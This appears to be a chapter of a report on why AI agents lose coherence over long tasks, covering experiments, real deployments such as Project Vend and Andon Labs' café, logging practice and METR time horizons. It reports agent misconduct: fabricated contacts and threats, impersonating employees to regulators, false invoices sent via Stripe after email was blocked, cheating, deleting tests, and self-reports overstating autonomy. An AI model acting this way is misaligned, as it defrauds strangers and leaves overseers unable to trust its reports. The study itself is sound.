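To fix an agent, its owner needs to know why it fails, not just when. If the shop agent orders the same coffee twice, the summary of its history may have omitted the earlier order, or the history may have been so long that the model overlooked it. A better summary would solve only the first problem. Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why agents do worse on longer jobs.

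| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | Each step stays equally risky, but more steps give more chances to fail | Compare a fresh agent's failure rate early and late in the job |
| Long context | Accuracy falls as the text grows, even if the extra text is irrelevant | Add irrelevant text without adding work |
| Compaction | The agent goes wrong on details that a summary dropped | Put the details back |
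| Early errors | Accuracy falls as mistakes accumulate in the history | Replace the mistakes with correct entries of the same length |
| Harder work | Late work defeats a fresh agent too | Give the late work to a fresh agent |

Several of these causes can act at once, and they are hard to separate because they grow together in an ordinary run. By day 60, the shop agent has taken more steps, read more text, gone through more compactions and made more mistakes than it had by day 10. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) lists further changes in agents that stay in service for a long time: the store of memories they search keeps growing, facts in it need revising, and their owners carry out maintenance.

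### More steps or more text

Mittal tried to separate the effects of the number of steps and the length of the text, using nine models and 10,664 runs on four synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In three, the agent keeps track of account balances, follows a variable through a series of assignments, or applies edits to a short string. In the fourth, it uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of links and can't plan the route in advance.

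For the three tasks without tools, Mittal presented the same operations in three ways. The slopes below show how much the log odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), change each time the number of steps doubles. The last column shows what each slope would mean for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at two steps.

| Version | What the model receives | Slope | Success at 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
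| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 61% |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with recent history and a carried-over state | −0.69 | 36% |
| Padded | All instructions in a single turn | −0.40 | 65% |

Shortening the text made the decline steeper, and the difference was too large to be chance, so long text doesn't seem to be the cause. Success in the padded version started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the natural one, so having many turns doesn't seem to be the cause either. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decay.

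The experiment doesn't establish this, because the compressed version also removed the agent's own earlier reasoning, as Mittal acknowledges. Losing that reasoning may explain the steeper decline. In the other two versions, the text grew along with the number of steps, and none of the three lengthened the text while keeping the work the same.

Accuracy per step falls from 0.58 to 0.44 during long runs, but this doesn't identify the cause either, because long text, lost information and early errors would each produce such a fall.

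Most of the models were small or old, such as Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and 32 steps is a short job for a current agent. On the tool task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16 steps. The success rates on this task are all multiples of 1/15, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Such a small sample may be why Qwen2.5-7B appears to do better at 16 steps (33%) than at four (7%).

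Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks need care too. The paper gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at 100. But a reliability of 0.61 at every step would give about 2% success at eight steps and practically zero at 100. The paper doesn't explain how it formed the average. The most likely explanation is that Mittal made a projection for each pair of model and task and then averaged the projections. If half the pairs had a reliability of 0.99 and half had 0.23, the mean would be 0.61, but average success would be 46% at eight steps and 18% at 100. The published 24% would then come from a minority of pairs that almost never fail a step, and would be a poor guide to how a typical agent performs.

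### Adding text without adding work

Other experiments have better isolated the effect of text length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on batches of items and padded each item with repeated filler such as "The grass is green." The padding more than doubled the average length of the text, but success rates for a given number of items stayed broadly similar.

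Extra text can still harm performance if the model has to keep track of something. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models updated a written counter at every step, and inserted blocks of text impaired their counting far more than their processing of the current item. A shop agent with a cluttered history might likewise write good emails but lose track of how much coffee it has in stock.

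Zhao found that a small amount of relevant text can also lower accuracy. In the arithmetic test described earlier, Qwen3-8B did worse on the first 24 steps when they were part of a 48-step problem. The effect was larger for gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps.

To find the reason, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists of numbers but asked for only the first 24 answers. The total drop in this experiment was 9.5 points. Longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points and asking for more answers lowered it by 1.3, while an extra sentence the test required raised it by 3.3. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, far too few to strain a context window, so the model may have had trouble picking the right number from a longer list. When Zhao wrote out every calculation in full, so that the model didn't need the lists or its own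 previous answer, the drop was only about 3.6 points.

Length explains less in more realistic programming work. *ProgramDistill* (2026) sorts tasks based on web apps into eight levels of depth. From the shallowest level to the deepest, the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the increase in prompt length came by level four, but scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with depth among runs with prompts of similar length, and within a single task, runs with longer prompts did slightly better. The deeper tasks therefore seem harder for reasons other than prompt length, though they may also require more steps.

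### Mistakes in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* has the clearest test of whether early errors make later work worse. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each five-letter word. At each turn, it looked up one word and added its number to a running total. The researchers scored only whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake didn't automatically make every later answer wrong.

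They then rewrote the model's past answers, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of turns and the format stayed the same, so only the errors changed. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long context does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

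The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. In models without reasoning, removing old history also reduced the effect. Removing history is easy when the task requires only the latest total, but a shop agent can't discard its record of unpaid bills.

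Current agents mostly use reasoning models, so this form of contamination may be less important than it was. But we can't rule it out yet, because an agent has to rely on its own history. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models took over an investment fund that had drifted from its goal. Most recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it.

### Whether memory is to blame

Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory size by giving GPT-4o mini the last 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its history, with five runs for each size. The agents with more memory did worse, which fits the idea that long text confuses a model. These agents didn't use their note-taking tools significantly less, so a change in note-taking probably doesn't explain the result. This is only modest evidence, because the test used one weak model and the results varied widely between runs.

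They also compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. The correlation across nine models was 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns. That conclusion is too strong, because the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81.

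The higher figure doesn't show that full memory causes failure either. An agent that writes little per simulated day will fill its memory late, and it may also have its first breakdown late because it has taken fewer steps by any given day. The order of events is a little more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full, so forgetting can't have been the cause in a typical run. For five other models, sales stopped 2 to 15 days after the memory filled, roughly as expected if the agents had lost important information and the machine kept selling its remaining stock. These dates are averages over five runs, so the comparison should be repeated for each run.

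On the two longer groups of tasks in *Beyond pass@1*, four of the ten models did about as well with the notepad as without it, and six did worse. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, 0.14 of the available credit. Two of the six lost only 0.03, the same as DeepSeek V3, which the paper counts as unaffected. Khanal and colleagues attribute the losses to overhead, since each note took a tool call to write and then reappeared in the prompt at every turn. The agents could also still see their ordinary history, so many notes probably repeated it. Notes seemed to help more in YC-Bench, where agents lose their older history.

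More recent results on compaction are mixed. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) kept the scaffold fixed and varied the limit on how much text could build up before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But on a test of replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when compaction came earliest and about 0.60 when the limit was 260,000 tokens or more, so keeping more of the history apparently helped this model.

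The quality of the summary also mattered for some models. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the same test fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Saving the full history in a file that the agent could consult didn't improve on ordinary summaries for any model. The scores come from three papers with two runs each, so small differences may be noise.

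*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports much greater losses. Its tasks all come from runs that succeeded without compaction. Agents completed 68.5% of these tasks with the best compaction method and 56.7% on average. Some of this loss may come from selecting successful runs, because an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt even with its full history.

Both studies suggest that compaction is dangerous when information is stored only in the context window. Salle and colleagues point out that agents in their tests could recover most lost information by rereading their own files, and in *CompAct-Bench*, agents coped better when their progress was saved outside the context window. *CompAct-Bench* also found that a summary can change the status of a fact without dropping it. For example, "the supplier may have shipped the coffee" could become "the supplier shipped the coffee", and a check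 for missing facts would not catch the change.

Timing can sometimes rule out compaction as the cause. When agents cheated in Salle and colleagues' tests, they began before the first compaction, so they can't have started because compaction removed the rules against cheating.

### When confusion makes runs longer

Long runs may also fail more often because failing agents take longer. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs in which agents fixing bugs in real software had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. It found that the agent had abandoned or destroyed its own progress in 21.7% of the shortest quarter of these runs and 63.7% of the longest quarter.

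Kim and colleagues count two kinds of collapse. In "confused thrashing", the agent edits the right file at least three times and none of the edits survives. In the other, it writes a nearly correct fix and later spoils it.

| Kind of collapse | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing | 10.5% | 52.9% |
| Spoiled fix | About 11% | About 11% |

Almost all of the increase comes from thrashing. Part of this follows from how thrashing is defined, since a short run has less room for three edits. Kim and colleagues also think the agents probably ran longer because they were thrashing. Difficult bugs could also cause both the extra attempts and the failures.

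The share of spoiled fixes stayed about the same, which suggests this kind of failure doesn't require a very long history. In one run, Qwen3-32B wrote a fix identical to the official one. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the program needed. Five runs in total contained a perfect fix that the agent later destroyed. All five fixes passed the full set of tests when Kim and colleagues restored them, so saving any version that passes the tests would have rescued these runs whatever the cause.

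*T1* (2026) describes a case where the cause is easier to see. While its developers were training an agent, a faulty setting made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary fail, leaving the agent with only a short fragment of its history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. The memory loss made the runs longer, but someone who saw only the run lengths might have concluded that long runs damage memory.

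### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause in the shop, a tester can extend the earlier comparison with a fresh agent. The tester saves the agent and the shop on day 60, then continues from several altered copies. They should choose the day in advance and include runs that are going well, because they can't learn what protects an agent from failed runs alone. Before making the copies, they should also repair any lasting damage, such as a duplicate order, so that a corrected history matches what is in the storeroom.

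Here is an invented set of results.

| Copy | Change | Serious failure within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 30% |
| Fresh | A short, accurate briefing replaces the history | 10% |
| Padded | The fresh copy also gets old product catalogues, up to the original's length | 11% |
| Restored | Facts lost in compaction replace irrelevant text in the original's history | 28% |
| Corrected | Correct entries of the same length replace the agent's mistakes | 12% |

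The fresh copy does much better than the original, so something in the original's history is harming its performance. Correcting the mistakes in that history removes most of the problem, so the tester should look for ways to keep old errors out of it. Restoring lost facts barely helps. The amount of text isn't the main cause either, because the padded copy does almost as well as the fresh one. But catalogues may be easier to ignore than old emails about coffee, so the padded test is worth repeating with text that resembles the agent's real work.

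If the fresh copy had also failed 30% of the time, the history would probably not be the cause. The tester could then run a fresh agent through the first week of the shop. A similar failure rate would point to a steady risk that compounds over time, while a much lower rate would suggest that the work had become harder by day 60.

Telling a 30% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 60 continuations of each copy, by a standard calculation. These should start from many different runs, since 60 continuations of one run would give results only for that run's history. The tester can save work by comparing the original with the fresh copy first and creating the other copies only if those two differ.

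*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies compaction with even less computation. It stops runs at many points and samples 24 possible next actions under each of four histories: the full record, the old summary followed by the recent record, the new summary, and the old summary alone. Each sample needs only one decision from the model instead of a simulated week. In the shop, if the agent reorders coffee after reading the new summary but not after reading the old summary and the recent record, the latest compaction is the likely cause. This method can miss damage that takes days to appear, so the tester should confirm the result with some full continuations.

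## Measuring agents in real deployments

Only real deployments can show whether agents fail as often in a real shop as in a simulated one. By late 2026, agents had run shops, a café and online businesses, and finished two mathematical projects that took weeks. People helped in almost all of these cases, and most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the agents.

| Deployment | Duration | Human help | Outcome | Evidence |
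|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one: Anthropic's office shop (2025) | About a month | Restocking, supplying goods, corrections | Lost money | Anthropic's report |
| Project Vend, phase two (2025) | Several months | Purchase approvals, deliveries, rescues | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Anthropic's report |
| AI Village's first project (2025) | 30 days, a few hours a day | Messages from viewers | About $2,000 for charity | Organiser's account, public recordings |
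| Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco (2026) | Five months by September | Clerks, staff who review decisions | $100,000 shrank to $60,000 | Operator's statements, reporters' visits |
| Andon Café in Stockholm (2026) | Seven months by November | Baristas | No profit | Operator's statements, press reports |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven businesses (2026) | Up to 72 hours | Staff stopped two runs | No revenue | Company's report and full logs |
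| Make Me a Million-Bench (2026) | 77 hours | None allowed | All 15 businesses lost money | Operator's results |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | 11 days | One researcher directed the agents | Complete | Anthropic's report, computer-checked proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups (2026) | 24 days | Staff directed the agents | Complete | Axiom Math's report, computer-checked proof |

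### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real counterpart to Vending-Bench. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose products, set prices and talked to customers in the office chat. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the shop was still partly simulated.

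Many of Claudius's mistakes showed bad judgement, such as selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Its handling of discount codes is better evidence of incoherence. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer worked for Anthropic. Claudius announced that it would abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days.

The best-known failure began on the afternoon of March 31, 2025, when Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it wrote that it had signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff replied that it had no body, it tried to send many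 emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day and wrote notes about a meeting that never happened, in which security had explained the confusion as a joke. After that, it went back to work.

The codebook above would count the episode as only a minor failure unless it cost the shop more than $200. But an agent that behaves like this could upset customers and colleagues, so a codebook for a real shop also needs a criterion for harm to people. The agent's recovery was incomplete, because one false belief had replaced another. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how it ended, which makes it hard to judge whether it would happen again.

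A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when weeks with a loss became rare. The agent now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had also given it a customer database, a display of what each item had cost and a procedure for checking prices before quoting them. Meanwhile, the staff who bought from it were getting tired of haggling. These changes overlapped, so we can't tell from the profits how much each one helped.

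Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so a tester who counted only discounts would have overestimated the improvement. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all night, a failure that a chart of weekly profits would not show. More forceful prompts eventually stopped this.

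People remained closely involved. The agent could not pay for goods, so a person had to make every purchase, and staff stepped in when Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. The shop also depended on customers not trying too hard to exploit it. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the setups from both phases, the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

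### A shop and a café

*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, Andon Labs considered the best models able to run a vending machine at a profit. In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of two larger businesses. Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Both businesses were still losing money in September. High rents and wages would make them difficult for a human manager too, so the losses alone are weak evidence about the agents' coherence.

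*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent managing Andon Market, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no further action. Andon Labs finally told it to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. The policy was still in Luna's memory, so Luna had failed to retrieve it and recovered through outside intervention. A log that recorded only the dismissal would omit that intervention and make the decision look like Luna's own initiative.

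Other help leaves no trace in the agent's log. A clerk at the shop told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. That request is harmless, but if he ignored an instruction that would have cost the shop $1,000, the log would show no failure.

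Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human decision-makers, which is hard to reconcile with the review of the dismissal. A Hacker News user had already asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. Luna replied in Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and took problems such as broken tools to "the Board". A summary like this can't replace the logs, especially from an agent that later lost track of its own policy.

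Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in Willison (2026). Whether the egg order was incoherent depends on whether Mona had been told about the kitchen, which a good log would show. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. That is misconduct, but it could be consistent with the goal of keeping the café open.

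The café took in about $4,659 in its first two weeks, or $333 a day. In May, AP (2026) reported total sales of more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of the starting budget. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. Ten purchases would have to average $33 each to match the opening weeks, so daily sales have almost certainly fallen. Mona may have become a worse manager, or people may have lost interest in a café run by an AI. Weekly figures for Mona's missed duties and contradictions would help distinguish between these explanations.

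### Shorter and interrupted runs

In the AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage launched in April 2025, several agents each have their own computer and work together through a group chat. Their first project, raising money for charity, lasted 30 days, but they worked for only a few hours a day. At two hours a day, that is 60 hours, less than three days of continuous running. Viewers could also write in the chat and might have corrected the agents' mistakes. The project shows that agents can return to a shared goal day after day. To measure how long they stay coherent without help, a tester would have to identify every viewer message that changed what an agent did.

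Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a more uniform test. The company gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites, but no customer paid them anything. They spent about $360 of their money, and running the models cost another $2,800.

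Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the test, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. These sleeps probably count as lost coherence, because the agents had plenty to do: they had no customers and had been told to start earning immediately.

The false invoices were misconduct rather than incoherence. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails them to recipients. It billed strangers for $12,350 of work they hadn't ordered, after considering in its reasoning whether this was too aggressive and concluding that it was a legitimate sales method. Grok 4.5 used the same trick to send invoices for $81.

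Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped both runs. A tester should not treat these as ordinary censored runs, because the company stopped them in response to the agents' own behaviour. The company also ran each model only once, which is too few runs to compare models. But it published the full logs of all seven agents, so outsiders can check its account and apply their own codebook.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* ran five businesses with each of three models and banned human help and unsolicited messages. Each business started with $1,000, and Faisal reports that they all lost money. The test is useful for measuring unattended work because it banned human help, but it can't show what happens after the fourth day.

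### Two proofs that took weeks

The clearest successes come from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

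For a project like this, agents rewrite the proof in a formal language that a proof checker such as Lean can read, and divide it into many small statements called lemmas. The checker accepts a lemma only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the lemmas it has already accepted. Otherwise it reports an error, and the agent tries again. An agent can leave a gap and carry on, but the checker tracks which results depend on the gap, and the proof isn't complete until someone fills it.

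A proof checker prevents mistakes from accumulating. Suppose a proof has 1,000 lemmas and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If wrong lemmas went unnoticed, the chance of a correct proof would be practically zero. If the checker rejects every wrong lemma and the agent can keep trying, the agent needs about 1,111 attempts on average, so mistakes slow the work but don't remain in the proof. The checker also makes forgetting less harmful, because a fresh agent can rely on the accepted lemmas without knowing their proofs.

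But a checker can't verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People have to read the final theorem and its definitions, which is easier for Fermat's short equation than for a classification that needs many definitions. The checker also doesn't stop an agent from repeating work or proving lemmas nobody needs, so some agents may have lost coherence during these projects without damaging the result. The projects lasted 11 and 24 days, but one agent's run may have been much shorter.

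### The silent-failure objection

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, doubts that long unattended coding runs are as successful as their owners believe. The agent fails at one task, reports success and builds the next task on top of the error, and nobody tests the result well enough to notice. Gorman writes in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that mutation testing usually reveals this. A developer deliberately puts small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. If the tests miss many of these faults, they may be missing the agent's mistakes too. Agents can also make a failing program look correct by deleting tests or writing the expected answers into the code.

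Agents can fail silently outside software too. When Luna lost track of its attendance policy, no error message appeared and the shop stayed open. However, Gorman's essay gives no figures for how often long runs fail this way, and it overstates one example when it says that a C compiler built by agents at Anthropic didn't work. In Anthropic's February 2026 account of the project, Nicholas Carlini reports that the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, although it relied on an existing compiler for part of the job.

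The two proofs are better evidence against Gorman, because the checker tested every step. They show that agents can produce a large, correct result over several weeks when a program can check each piece. They don't show how often such projects succeed, and people directed the agents in both, so Gorman is right to ask for evidence of *reliable* autonomy. His further suggestion that nobody will ever achieve it with similar technology goes well beyond his evidence.

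A shop can check an agent's results with tests that the agent can't change. A program can compare deliveries with orders every night, and an outside accountant can check the books once a month. No test can determine whether a discount was wise as conclusively as a proof checker can verify a proof, so some failures will still go unnoticed.

### What a deployment log must record

Testers can estimate failure rates from real deployments only if the operator records more than the agent's tool calls.

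| Entry | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Start and stop | Planned length, actual dates, hours of operation and the reason for stopping |
| Human interventions | Who did what and when, what prompted it, and any instruction from the agent that a person refused or ignored |
| Changes to the system | Every new model, prompt, tool or memory setting, with the date and the reason |
| Failures | Severity, onset, first visible damage, recovery and who made the repair |
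| Abandoned runs | The same details as for completed runs |

The type of intervention matters. Carrying boxes for the agent is part of the job's design, whereas reminding it of a forgotten policy is a rescue. Reviewing its purchases is somewhere in between, because a reviewer who approves every purchase has prevented nothing, but one who refuses even a single purchase may have prevented a serious failure.

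When the operator changes the model or scaffold, the tester should end the current run and start a new one. The old run can count as censored if the change was routine, such as a scheduled upgrade. If the operator made the change because the agent was having problems, the coders should check whether a serious failure had already begun before they count the run as censored. Without this rule, a new model's strengths could hide the old one's failures, as could easily happen with Project Vend's profits.

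### How missing records bias the estimate

Unrecorded help makes an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose the shop agent runs for 100 days and has two serious failures, while a clerk corrects eight other mistakes without recording them. Based on the log, the agent fails once every 50 days. If all eight mistakes would have become serious, it would have failed about every ten days without the clerk. Nobody can know how each mistake would have turned out, so the tester should report both figures. An owner considering letting the clerk go should plan for a failure about every ten days.

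Selective publication distorts the picture further. If a share *s* of all runs succeed, and operators publish a share *a* of the successes and *b* of the failures, the success rate among published runs is

*s* · *a* / (*s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b*)

An agent with a 5% chance of failing each day completes 30 days in about 21% of runs. If operators publish half of their successful runs and a tenth of their failed ones, 58% of the published runs will be successes.

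The bias can also go the other way, because a café that orders 120 eggs without having a stove makes a better news story than one that orders the right amount of milk. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) presents incidents and examples of misbehaviour from its vending machines. Collections like this help testers find types of failure to add to a codebook, but to calculate an incident rate, testers also need to know how many days the machines ran in total.

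The best remedy is for operators to register each run publicly before it starts, with its planned length and what will count as failure. Readers can then see which runs were never published. If an operator registers 20 runs and publishes only five, all of them successful, the success rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

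## Reading the trend in task length

Deployments with complete logs are too rare, and too different from one another, to show how fast agents are improving. METR's time horizon provides a longer and more consistent record. It measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for them. The figure has grown from seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. This growth does not show that agents will soon run unattended for weeks, because the time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run unattended.

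### From timed experts to one number

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. In one example from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a Python program by making it run on a graphics processor.

To find a task's length, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

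The agent attempts each task six times. Before that, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold, so the result describes the model in a scaffold that suits it. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also uses for maths problems. It can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

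Here *t* is the human task time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on 30-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Eight hours is 16 times as long as 30 minutes, and the odds are one-sixteenth as high, so the odds halve each time the task length doubles, and β is 1. The odds are 2 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 1 at two hours, so the 50% horizon is two hours.

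| Human task time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% (the 80% horizon) |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% (the 50% horizon) |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 5% |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons varies between models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon, as in this example. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a factor of 14. Someone who saw only the 14.5-hour figure could easily trust that agent with work that it fails far more than 20% of the time.

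### What a 50% success rate means

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks. METR says that its success depends partly on the task and partly varies between attempts at the same task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

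This affects how much a second attempt helps. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt would raise its chance of completing a randomly chosen task from 50% to 58%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, a second attempt would raise that to 75%. The boundaries between the thirds are also uncertain because METR makes so few runs of each task. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six attempts, so GPT-5 might sometimes fail some of the tasks it completed in every run.

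The curve therefore combines capability (which tasks an agent can do) with coherence (how reliably it does them). A model that learned to solve a new kind of problem would get a longer horizon even if it lost track of its work as often as before. Growth in the horizon can't show how much either one improved.

### Long tasks and long runs

Agents usually work faster than people, so the time a task takes a person is usually longer than the agent's running time. METR attributes much of this speed to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program correctly on the first attempt and look up less. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a 40-hour task in eight hours. A time horizon of a working week may therefore come from runs of less than a day, which are too short to reveal the failures that appear in the second month of running a shop.

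A long series of short problems isn't a long task either, because many people could divide it up. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Such a task requires coherence, but it has a clear end, unlike running a shop, where someone has to keep answering suppliers for as long as it stays open.

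### The trend since 2019

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. The horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2, the first model in that period, to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last. That is almost 11 doublings in 72 months, or one about every 6.7 months.

The table gives some of METR's estimates. They come from different versions of its task collection, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

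| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

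METR released a revised task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Zhao counts 170 tasks in the public data for the original version and 228 in the new one, with 155 in both, so METR added 73 tasks and dropped 15. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, the added tasks took people longer and the dropped ones were flawed. The commentary estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold per year, doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

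The horizons soon outgrew the new collection too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained, that forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. (METR had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which probably explains why this was below its first estimate of 14.5 hours.)

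METR's estimate of the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. To find the 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and it had few that were long enough for the best agents to fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

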